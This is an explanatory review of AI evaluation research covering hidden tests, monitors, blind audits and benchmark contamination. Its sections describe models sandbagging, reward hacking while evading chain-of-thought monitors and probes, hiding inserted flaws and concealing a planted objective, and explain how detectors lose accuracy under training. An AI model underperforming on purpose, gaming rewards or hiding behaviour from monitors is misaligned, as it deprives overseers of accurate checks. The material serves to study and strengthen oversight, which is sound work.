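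Penalties can also work if outsiders can detect cheating. A fine deters the developer if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the 5 units it gains from a dishonest sale. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine has to be more than 50 units, which a small company might be unable to pay. At that chance of detection, the threat of losing all future customers, worth 3.3 units per model, would deter only a developer that expected to make more than 15 further models. Training on test items may leave little evidence, so the chance of detection could well be low.

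A technical barrier blocks access to the test, so it does not depend on catching people who break the rules. For example, the evaluator could run the test in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can check. But trainers might still get the test items by another route, such as from a careless evaluator, so the developer may also need a trustworthy third party.

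The evaluator may also want the developer to be unable to see the test. Prompts that took an evaluator months to write lose much of their value once the developer has them, and an evaluator that expects this may not write them. Economists call this a hold-up problem. In a 2023 version of *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman cite research showing that a stronger party can encourage a weaker one to invest by publicly committing not to obtain the weaker party's private information.

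### Helpers and managers who know too much

An agent can also be worse off because someone on its side has information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. The defender then gets an AI helper that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the helper reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the payoff is 3. But if the helper is silent, the attacker can infer that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

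The defender would be better off if the helper had committed to silence. Without a commitment, silence cannot last, because a helper that knows the defender is strong always gains by revealing it. In another example, the helper informs the defender privately. The attacker knows the defender will be informed and changes its attack, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

A developer with a private test score is in a position similar to the first defender's. If developers with good scores publish them, customers will take silence as a sign of a bad score. A developer that could prove it had never run the test would avoid this suspicion, but its customers would lose useful information about its model.

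Ignorance can also make a threat more believable. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that an employer can lose by getting cheaper information about a worker's performance, because threats may become harder to commit to. Suppose a manager threatens to take a project away from any team whose model fails a safety test. If she learns only that the model failed, replacing the team may be her best choice. But if she can find out why, she may conclude that the team is capable but was careless, and keep it because a new team would do worse. A team that expects this has less reason to be careful.

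Crémer's argument gives a reason to limit what managers learn about a failure, whether or not trainers see the test items. The disadvantage is that a manager who knows less will sometimes replace a good team that was unlucky. Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), finds that restricting information can also give workers a stronger incentive to reveal what they privately know.

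### Committing to a deployment rule

Evaluators can commit themselves too, by announcing in advance what a model will be allowed to do after each possible test result. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies such rules when the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model can imitate a less capable one by failing questions it could answer, but it cannot imitate a more capable one.

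Their model can be read as a problem of setting a spending limit. The right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI knows this amount but wants to exceed it by b, its bias, and it cannot spend more than c, its capability. The evaluator does not know the right amount and can only cap spending. Its loss is the squared difference between the actual and right amounts. A low cap prevents some overspending but also blocks some correct spending. If the evaluator knew both b and c, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b.

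In practice, the evaluator has to rely on a test of capability. If a lower score led to a higher cap, capable models would sandbag to get it, so the cap must never fall as the score rises. Whether this rule costs the evaluator anything depends on how bias varies with capability:

- **More capable models are less biased.** Suppose b = 0.5 − 0.4c. The best cap is 0.5 for a model with capability 0.5 and 0.9 for one with capability 1. Since the cap rises with capability, no model gains by sandbagging, and the evaluator does as well as if it had known each model's capability and bias.
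- **More capable models are more biased.** Suppose b = 0.4c − 0.1. The best cap is about 0.79 for a model with capability 0.79, but only 0.7 for one with capability 1. The more capable model would therefore imitate the less capable one. The evaluator can do no better than to set one cap for every model, which would be about 0.75 if capabilities were evenly spread between 0.5 and 1. It does not need a test to do that.

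If moderately capable models are the most biased, the best rule sets the same cap for a range of them and a higher cap for the most capable models, which can prove their capability by passing harder tests.

The evaluator has to keep to the rule it announced. If capable models are more biased, an evaluator that ran the test anyway would be tempted to lower the cap to 0.7 after a top score, and models that predicted this would have a reason to score lower. Not running the test would remove the temptation.

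These results concern the model's incentives, not the trainers'. Hiding the questions from trainers would not stop a model from deliberately answering incorrectly. The results also assume that the model knows how its score will affect its permissions, and that the evaluator knows how bias changes with capability, which may be what the evaluator most needs to find out. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified.

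### What the developer gives up

The customer example so far leaves out the possibility of repairing a model by training it on the test items. Suppose such training repairs half of the unsafe models that fail, and every retrained model passes the old test. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected payoff | Customer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The items stay sealed | 3.3 | 5.4 |
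| Trainers see the items after a failure and the model retakes the same test | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trainers see the items after a failure and the model takes a new hidden test | 4.3 | 6.8 |

In the second arrangement, the customer cannot tell retrained models from those that passed the first time. It still buys, because about 84% of the models are now safe. The developer sells every model, so it does not want to be locked out of the test items, although the customer would prefer a lock. The developer wants the lock only if training on the items would repair less than about 19% of the unsafe models that fail, because above that rate the customer would buy without one. The customer prefers the lock unless training would repair more than about 69%. Between these two rates, customers or regulators would have to insist on the lock.

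The third arrangement is best for the customer, and it gives the developer more than keeping the items sealed does. It requires a second test that is as accurate as the first and stays accurate after the developer trains on the first test's items. The evaluator has to pay for writing the second test, and may need another after each failure.

People can also use ignorance to avoid blame. In the earlier version of their paper, Taneva and Wiseman mention drug company executives and regulators who refused to hear detailed results from ongoing clinical trials so that they could deny responsibility if a drug proved unsafe, and cite the licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. A developer that commits not to see test questions can still receive the verdict and act on it, but one that also refuses the verdict may release a model it could have known was dangerous.

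## Experiments: detectors kept out of training, and blind audits

In the last example, the customer did best when the evaluator had a second hidden test that stayed accurate after the developer trained on the first. Researchers have begun to check whether real tests stay accurate in this way. Most of their experiments concern *detectors*, meaning any imperfect measures of misbehaviour. Examples include the 500 prompts, a probe, and a *monitor*, which is a second language model that reads the first one's output and rates how suspicious it looks.

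A developer can train a model against one detector, by penalising whatever it flags, and keep a second out of training to check the result. Even if nobody leaks the second detector, a model that learns to hide a fault from the first may also hide it from the second.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each response a score, with higher scores for more suspicious responses. Researchers usually summarise its accuracy as the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

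A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many bad responses. Most responses are good, so users must set the threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms. The next table assumes that the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold flags 1% of good responses.

| AUROC | Share of bad responses caught |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 14% |
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
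| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.996 | 92% |

### Training against one detector can spoil another

One experiment measured this spillover in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model earned a reward for writing short programs that passed a test it could see. It could cheat by hard-coding the expected answer, which is a form of *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward that rose with one detector's suspicion score, then checked how all the detectors had changed.

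The study used six detectors. Four were monitors based on either Claude 3 Haiku or a DeepSeek chat model. Each monitor read either the program alone or the program together with the trained model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Haiku was the weaker monitor, with an AUROC of 0.9 before training, compared with 0.99 for DeepSeek. The other two detectors were probes, one for deception in general and one for reward hacking on these tasks.

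A detector can fail in two ways. The model *evades* it if cheating gets lower scores than before. The detector *degrades* if it gets worse at separating cheating from honest work. A detector can be evaded without degrading. For example, if the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for cheating and from 0.4 to 0 for honest programs, an alarm set at 0.7 will miss most of the cheating. But the gap between the averages is unchanged, so an alarm reset to 0.25 would still work.

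Most detectors degraded slightly even when the researchers applied no penalty. Training against the weak monitors degraded the probes further, and training against a probe further degraded all the monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the strong monitors seemed to make most of the other detectors more accurate.

The model rarely fooled the strong monitors. When it did lower their scores, the weak monitors' scores fell by at least as much. Evasion of a weak monitor carried over much less to the probes. When one weak monitor's average score for cheating fell from 0.90 to 0.80, one probe's estimated score fell only from 0.80 to about 0.79.

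In one of the worst runs, the researchers trained against the weak monitor that read both the reasoning and the program. The strong monitor that read the same material was kept out of training, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.81. By the table above, the share of cheating it caught would have fallen from 92% to 14%. It still gave cheating high scores, so the model had not evaded it, but it now gave honest programs high scores too. The weak monitors and both probes became useless.

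These results come from a few dozen training runs with one model and one kind of task, and the margins of error are wide. They show that spillover can happen, but give little indication of how large it would be elsewhere. The researchers advise developers not to rely on a held-out detector unless they have evidence, or a theoretical reason, that it will survive the training they plan to do. A detector can stop working even if it is kept out of training.

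Most of the detectors that degraded did so gradually, so a developer could catch the problem by checking them a few times during training. But if the developer keeps adjusting training in response to those checks, this adaptive reuse will make the held-out detector less reliable, as it does with hidden tests. Resetting the alarm threshold after training is safer, but requires some responses the developer already knows are good or bad.

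### Fitting a new probe after training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused dangerous requests and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse them, and trained both to be less harmful. They trained a third model, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. At each step, the model wrote responses, a probe scored its activations, and the training adjusted the weights to lower the score. A second term in the training objective kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original answers.

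When the probe stayed fixed, its penalty soon fell to zero, but the models did not improve, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the models changed, harmfulness fell substantially. The share of honest answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, these had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, they had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes therefore worked almost as well after training as before, although the harmfulness probes were not very good even on the original models. If the assumptions behind the table hold, the harmfulness probes would catch less than a third of harmful responses at a 1% false alarm rate.

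Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, had worried about this method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on the wider dispute ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), quotes his view that developers could probably fit a working new probe after training against a fixed one. But he feared that training against a regularly updated probe would leave models with nothing a probe could detect, which did not happen in these three models.

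The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they held different things constant. In the coding experiment, probes made before training read the trained model's new text through an unchanged copy of the original model, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in what the model wrote. In the second experiment, new probes read the trained model's own activations on a fixed set of labelled examples. This showed that the model still represented harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a probe would catch harmful text the model itself wrote, which might look unlike the examples.

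The incentives also differed. Training rewarded the coding model for cheating and penalized it for getting caught, so it gained most by cheating undetected. Nothing in the second experiment rewarded harmful or dishonest responses. This difference matters under the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues (described in the essay on monitors), which sorts rewards before training by whether the output reward conflicts with the reasoning reward. They found that conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. A developer could use such a framework to predict which held-out detectors are at risk.

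The experiments agree that a probe fitted before training can become unreliable during it. Fitting a new one helps if the developer has labelled examples of the fault. The developer can get these for harmful requests, but not for a fault that nobody has noticed.

Lower harmfulness also did not always mean better behaviour. The trained models often changed the subject or, especially in the case of the Mistral model, produced garbled text, and they almost never refused openly. The probe penalised signs of harm but did not specify what a good answer would be. A developer who checked only the harmfulness score, without reading the responses, would miss this behaviour.

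### Repairing a monitor's accuracy

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the monitorability of a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought. At the start, the model cheated on 86% of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

They then trained the model to write reasoning that made its final answer easier to predict. This training used no monitor's scores, so it gave the model no particular monitor to evade. A second term in the training discouraged the model from changing what it would answer after a given piece of reasoning. Afterwards the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated less often, on 27% of tasks, so the share of tasks with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%.

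Without the second term, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20% of the other responses. So developers can restore part of a monitor's accuracy without training on its scores. But Anwar and colleagues knew how bad the damage was because they had further program tests that the model had not seen. A developer without such tests might not know the monitor needed repair.

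### When training against a detector produces honesty

Whether a model becomes honest or evasive seems to depend partly on how good the detector is. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a chatbot trained to give answers that human raters prefer. The raters preferred deceptive answers unless a lie detector that reads the model's activations had flagged them.

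In one version, the model learned from its own new responses, and the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The model then learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time, according to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. It lied less than 25% of the time if any one of three things changed:

- The detector caught more than about 80% of lies.
- The training kept the model close to its honest starting point.
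- The model learned from a fixed set of responses instead of its own new ones.

The exact thresholds may not apply to other models, and a model that lies nearly a quarter of the time is still a poor result. In one example that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, their detector depended mainly on whether a statement was true, but partly on irrelevant features of the text.

The essay describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests using several different detectors. The researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert hidden flaws into programs without being caught by a monitor. When they trained it against a single monitor, which saw either only the code or both the code and the reasoning, the model could use its reasoning to get better at hiding flaws. When they trained it against both monitors together, the reasoning monitor caught the model if it used its reasoning this way.

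An OpenAI experiment had a worse outcome. After researchers penalised a coding model for signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the model continued to cheat, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious. The monitor had access only to the reasoning. One critic, Josh Levy, argues that if the monitor had also had access to the model's actions, solving the problems honestly might have been easier for the model.

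### Do developers need a held-out measure of alignment?

Some researchers think developers should never train against detectors that read a model's reasoning or internal activations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique", because it teaches the model to defeat the tools that would reveal its misbehaviour. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on ratings of a model's output, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

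Nanda replies that all alignment training relies on an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internal activations, and thinks experiments should settle which stand-ins are safe. Bronson Schoen, another researcher quoted in the essay, argues that the choice matters because it determines what a developer can still check. A developer that trains only on outputs can still look for misbehaviour in the reasoning, and one that trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations. If a developer trains on the activations and no longer detects misbehaviour, the training may only have hidden it there too.

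Schoen also expects companies to use any method that works well unless someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that activations can support many kinds of detector, so non-linear probes or other tools may still work if linear probes fail. The spillover between probes and monitors in the coding experiment shows that it is possible, but not guaranteed, that other detectors will still work.

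*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between the two. It accepts that a detector is much more informative if it played no part in training, and that holding some detectors back may be very important. But it also argues that, with enough variety, developers could plausibly train against every detector they have and be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. On this view, a held-out measure matters less than many people think. Parents, after all, don't usually avoid teaching a child a good behaviour just to test whether the child picks it up unprompted.

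A developer that trains against all of its detectors can't tell whether the model has improved or has learned to evade them, because the detectors would give good scores either way. In the encouraging experiments, the researchers could tell the difference because they knew which answers were lies or which programs contained flaws. A developer that gives up its own held-out measure is therefore relying on other people's held-out measures of other models. This may be reasonable if its model and training method closely resemble theirs, but it is hard to justify for a much more capable model.

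How much a developer needs a held-out measure also depends on the fault. The essay supports training away careless work and reward hacking more readily than *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy that model. Users will notice some careless work even if every detector misses it, whereas a scheming model would try to hide its scheming. The detectors most worth keeping out of training are therefore those for faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

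An Anthropic Fellows project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), shows one way to divide the available tests. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on several safety benchmarks at once. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark left out of this process, on multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three.

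The audits and the larger models make this stronger evidence than a held-out benchmark alone, because they differ more from the tests the agents were trying to pass. The project relied on failures that public benchmarks already measure. If the held-out benchmark was also public, the agents may have known about it from their own training, so it would have been held out but not blinded. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, did worse than the best agents.

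### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Benchmarks can measure only faults that someone has already described. In a blind auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and doesn't tell the investigators what it is. Blinding the investigators, rather than the trainers, tests whether their auditing methods can find a fault they don't already know about.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. The red team, which planted the fault, worked behind an information barrier. It gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, which imitate human raters to score responses during training.

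The red team first trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and research summaries, describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. These included scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and left out the other five. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

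The red team used the five held-out errors to check whether the model had learned the general objective or only 47 separate habits. With only the habits, it would have had no reason to exploit the other five errors, but it did exploit them, along with new errors described to it during a conversation. The team got similar results when they repeated the training with two other sets of five errors held out. The red team could therefore be fairly confident that the model had the general objective, which they needed to know to grade the investigators' reports.

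Four teams of investigators had about three days. They began with an open search for worrying behaviour. The red team would then ask them to explain why the model ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself, an odd habit that exploited one of the five held-out errors. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the reward models' 52 supposed errors and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Found the objective | Hours with at least one person working | Total researcher-hours |
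|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without one type of interpretability tool | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The successful teams' times measure how long they took to discover that the model knew about the errors. All three did so by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 documents in the main set of training data. Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only sent it prompts, so access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, but the comparison isn't exact because its members came from outside Anthropic and had a day less for the second part. Marks and colleagues believe that a team without the data could in principle have succeeded.

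Team 1's time is also unrepresentative, because the organisers made it a separate team only after it had succeeded. They had planned for a single team to use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. One member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team had woken up. The organisers then split the team so that the others could continue without knowing the answer.

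After the game, the researchers studied eight auditing techniques without blinding. An ordinary search for documents similar in meaning to the phrase that had led Team 1 to its discovery ranked one of the invented documents twentieth. So the game is weak evidence that auditors need sparse autoencoders, though these worked in some cases where the search failed. For some other techniques, the researchers had to guess whether a blinded auditor would have thought to try them. They concluded that they would need more blinded experiments to judge how much interpretability tools help.

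### A blind audit for sandbagging

The Anthropic game used only one model, which had a fault, so the investigators ran no risk of accusing a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that risk. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the safety research group FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models for the main game. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were benign but might have odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The investigators, called the blue team, did not know which models were which or how the red team had trained them.

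To confirm which models were sandbagging, the red team gave each sandbagging model a password that restored its performance. The model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. The benign models had to score within 5 points of the originals on every task included in the game.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their first-phase results before the second phase, so they could not use them to improve their later verdicts. A verdict counted as correct if they gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or a benign one at most 50%.

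| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

After the first phase, the blue team reported that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. It judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. Five models are too few to show that the blue team did worse than chance, but the results give no reason to trust its methods.

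The game also tested held-out detectors. The rules allowed the red team to train its models against detectors that used only text, but not against probes or other tools that used activations. The probes gave better evidence than the text. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms on benign models. The blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. A held-out detector may keep some of its accuracy and still be of little use if its users can't tell true alarms from false ones.

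Training the models worked better. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked answer from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. This did not always reveal which models had been sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do can still use the higher score. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging, but later analysis suggests that they would probably have caught it.

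An evaluator using this method must be able to train a copy of the model, which API access may not allow. It must also set aside a few test questions for the training, and if the developer does the training, the evaluator must reveal those questions to the developer. Worked answers from other kinds of test did not restore performance, so the evaluator can't keep its questions secret by supplying examples from an unrelated test.

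### What planted faults leave open

Researchers plant faults so they can check the investigators' answers, but planting also affects how easy the faults are to find. In the Anthropic game, the training data included documents that explicitly described the errors behind the model's objective. An objective that arises by accident may not appear in any document, so the search that worked for three teams could fail. The red team had also trained the model only briefly to conceal its objective, and a more capable model might conceal it better.

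The sandbagging game may have been too hard because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so their reasoning contained no plan for the blue team to find. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. But the game may also have been too easy, since such a model might resist the training that easily restored the performance of the password-controlled models. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and only one blue team took part.

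Success in such a game therefore shows that a method can find a particular kind of fault, but not how often it would find others. Failure is more useful as a warning, because a method that misses a planted fault needs more evidence before anyone relies on it to clear a model for release. But a red team may deliberately hide a fault better than training would by accident, so a method that fails the game could still catch some unplanned faults. Auditors could test this on older models whose faults were discovered only after release, as long as the auditors didn't already know about those faults.

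## Observations: what happened to leaked, hidden and funded benchmarks

A model's score on a public benchmark may be too high because the questions were in its training data. Outsiders can rarely check, since few developers publish that data. Researchers can measure the effect more directly by training their own models on data that includes a known amount of test material.

### How much leaked questions raise a score

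Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They varied the model size from 34 million to 344 million parameters and the number of copies from 0 to 3,162, training a separate model for each combination.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained without it. With about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its data. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

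The models had memorised solutions and learned almost no mathematics. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, no model in the comparison solved more than 0.04% of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to each token of the correct solutions. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated the best result that training on clean data could give with unlimited computing power, which works out at a typical probability of about 3% per token. Almost all the contaminated models did better than that, including most of those trained on a single copy of the test. The estimate extrapolates a long way from five small models, but it suggests that a leak can change a model's probabilities well before it changes the score.

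Later training can change the effect of a leak. Training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. Training on MATH's separate set of practice problems made the test solutions more probable for models that had seen few copies, but less probable for models that had seen more than ten. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting memorised solutions, and most of them got better at problems with changed numbers. A developer who saw only the results on the original test could wrongly conclude that the practice problems had made these models worse.

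The evaluator's settings also affect how much a leak helps. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model reproducing a long memorized solution has many chances to pick a wrong token and depart from the memorized text.

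The threshold of 100 copies probably does not apply to commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text. Ten copies of MATH would make up about one part in 700,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set, but larger models memorise more from each copy. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which leaked test material inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1-billion-parameter model.

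### Signs of leaks in released models

For released models, the evidence is indirect. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 filled in masked answers from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge, 57% of the time. Both findings concern models that are now old. They also show only that the models had probably seen test material, not how much this raised their scores, if at all.

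Testing models on newly written questions gives a better estimate of the inflation. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop further. The most capable models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Public questions had therefore inflated some scores, but by much less than in the MATH experiment, where scores rose from near zero to near the maximum.

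Developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, but simple filters look for matching strings of words. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that leaked material can get past these filters if it is paraphrased or translated. In one experiment, training a model on foreign-language versions of English tests raised its scores on the English originals.

### Practising for a kind of question

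A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test questions. A developer who knows that a test is multiple-choice can have the model practise on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this *training on the test task*. The paper does not regard it as cheating, because preparing a model for the work it will have to do is a normal part of development. But it makes scores hard to compare when some models have practised more than others.

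The researchers tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to this first stage of training. For the same computing power, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

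They then trained every model on the same practice questions: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

After the practice, models trained with more computing power still did better, and computing power explained over 95% of the remaining variation, so the result did not come from practice simply pushing every model up to the same score. The researchers also reproduced the original lead by giving some of the older models practice and comparing them with the same models without it. The practised versions led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further practice for both groups removed the lead.

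Another experiment helps to separate the effects of practice from those of leaked questions. In two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluator usually gives the model a question without the answer options, then checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The researchers rewrote these tests as multiple-choice questions and converted MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format.

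| Test | Are the options shown? | Difference between newer and older models | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | 7 points | Less than 1 point |
| MMLU | No | Less than 1 point | Not reported |
| ARC | Yes | 12 points | About 1 point |
| ARC | No | Less than 1 point | Not reported |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 11 points | About 1 point |
| HellaSwag | No | About 1 point | Not reported |

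No difference of about 1 point or less was statistically significant. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have kept at least some of their lead without the answer options. They seem instead to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this, because a new, hidden multiple-choice test would probably have shown much the same lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that unequal practice exaggerated recent progress about sixfold for a given amount of computing power.

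Their remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test. The material need not resemble the test closely, since the questions used for MMLU also removed the lead on ARC and HellaSwag. But the evaluator needs more than API access to do this, as with the training that exposed sandbagging. An evaluator with only API access can at least vary the test's format.

An evaluator may want developers to train for a safety test. Training a model to refuse thousands of dangerous requests may make it safer, even if the developer does it only to pass. But the test may have a narrower format than real misuse. If each of the 500 hidden prompts is a single message that openly asks for something dangerous, a model could learn to refuse all such messages and still help a user who spreads the same request over ten innocent-looking ones.

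### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena avoids the problem of old questions because its visitors write new ones every day. They vote between replies from two anonymous models, and the site converts the votes into a rating for each model. A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness. Some companies could enter several versions of a model under false names, see the ratings, and publish only the one they liked. From January to March 2025, the researchers repeatedly sampled contests on the site and identified the hidden entrants. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found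 none from academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are identical. Suppose each version has a true rating of 1,200, and chance in the voting gives the measured ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The next table shows the highest measured rating, on average.

| Versions tested | Average of the highest rating | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
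| 1 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 20 |

The inflation is proportional to the standard deviation, so collecting four times as many votes for each version would halve it.

In practice, the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 1,200. The top-rated of 27 versions would then have a measured rating of about 1,245 on average and a true rating of about 1,236. Of the 45-point gain, 9 points are due to luck and would disappear in a new round of voting on the chosen version. The other 36 reflect a real preference among Arena voters. But a rival that could enter only one version had no chance to pick its best, so the ranking would still be a poor guide to which company generally makes better models.

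Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Given the reported margins of error, a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

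The paper is less clear about the total effect. Its text says that testing 20 versions gained about 50 points in a simulation, but its summary of the same section says that testing ten gained about 100. Random variation in the votes alone could not produce either gain at the precision of the real experiment, so both must depend heavily on how much the simulated versions differed.

The Arena also gave companies data they could train on, because it sends each visitor's prompt to the developers whose models will answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the prompts. To measure the effect of such data, they trained models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased a model's success rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the gains on other tasks were small.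 This is another case of training for a kind of question, because one month's prompts resemble the next month's. ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the gain with human voters could differ.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in how the Arena treats its entrants. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that their model was appearing less often than proprietary ones.

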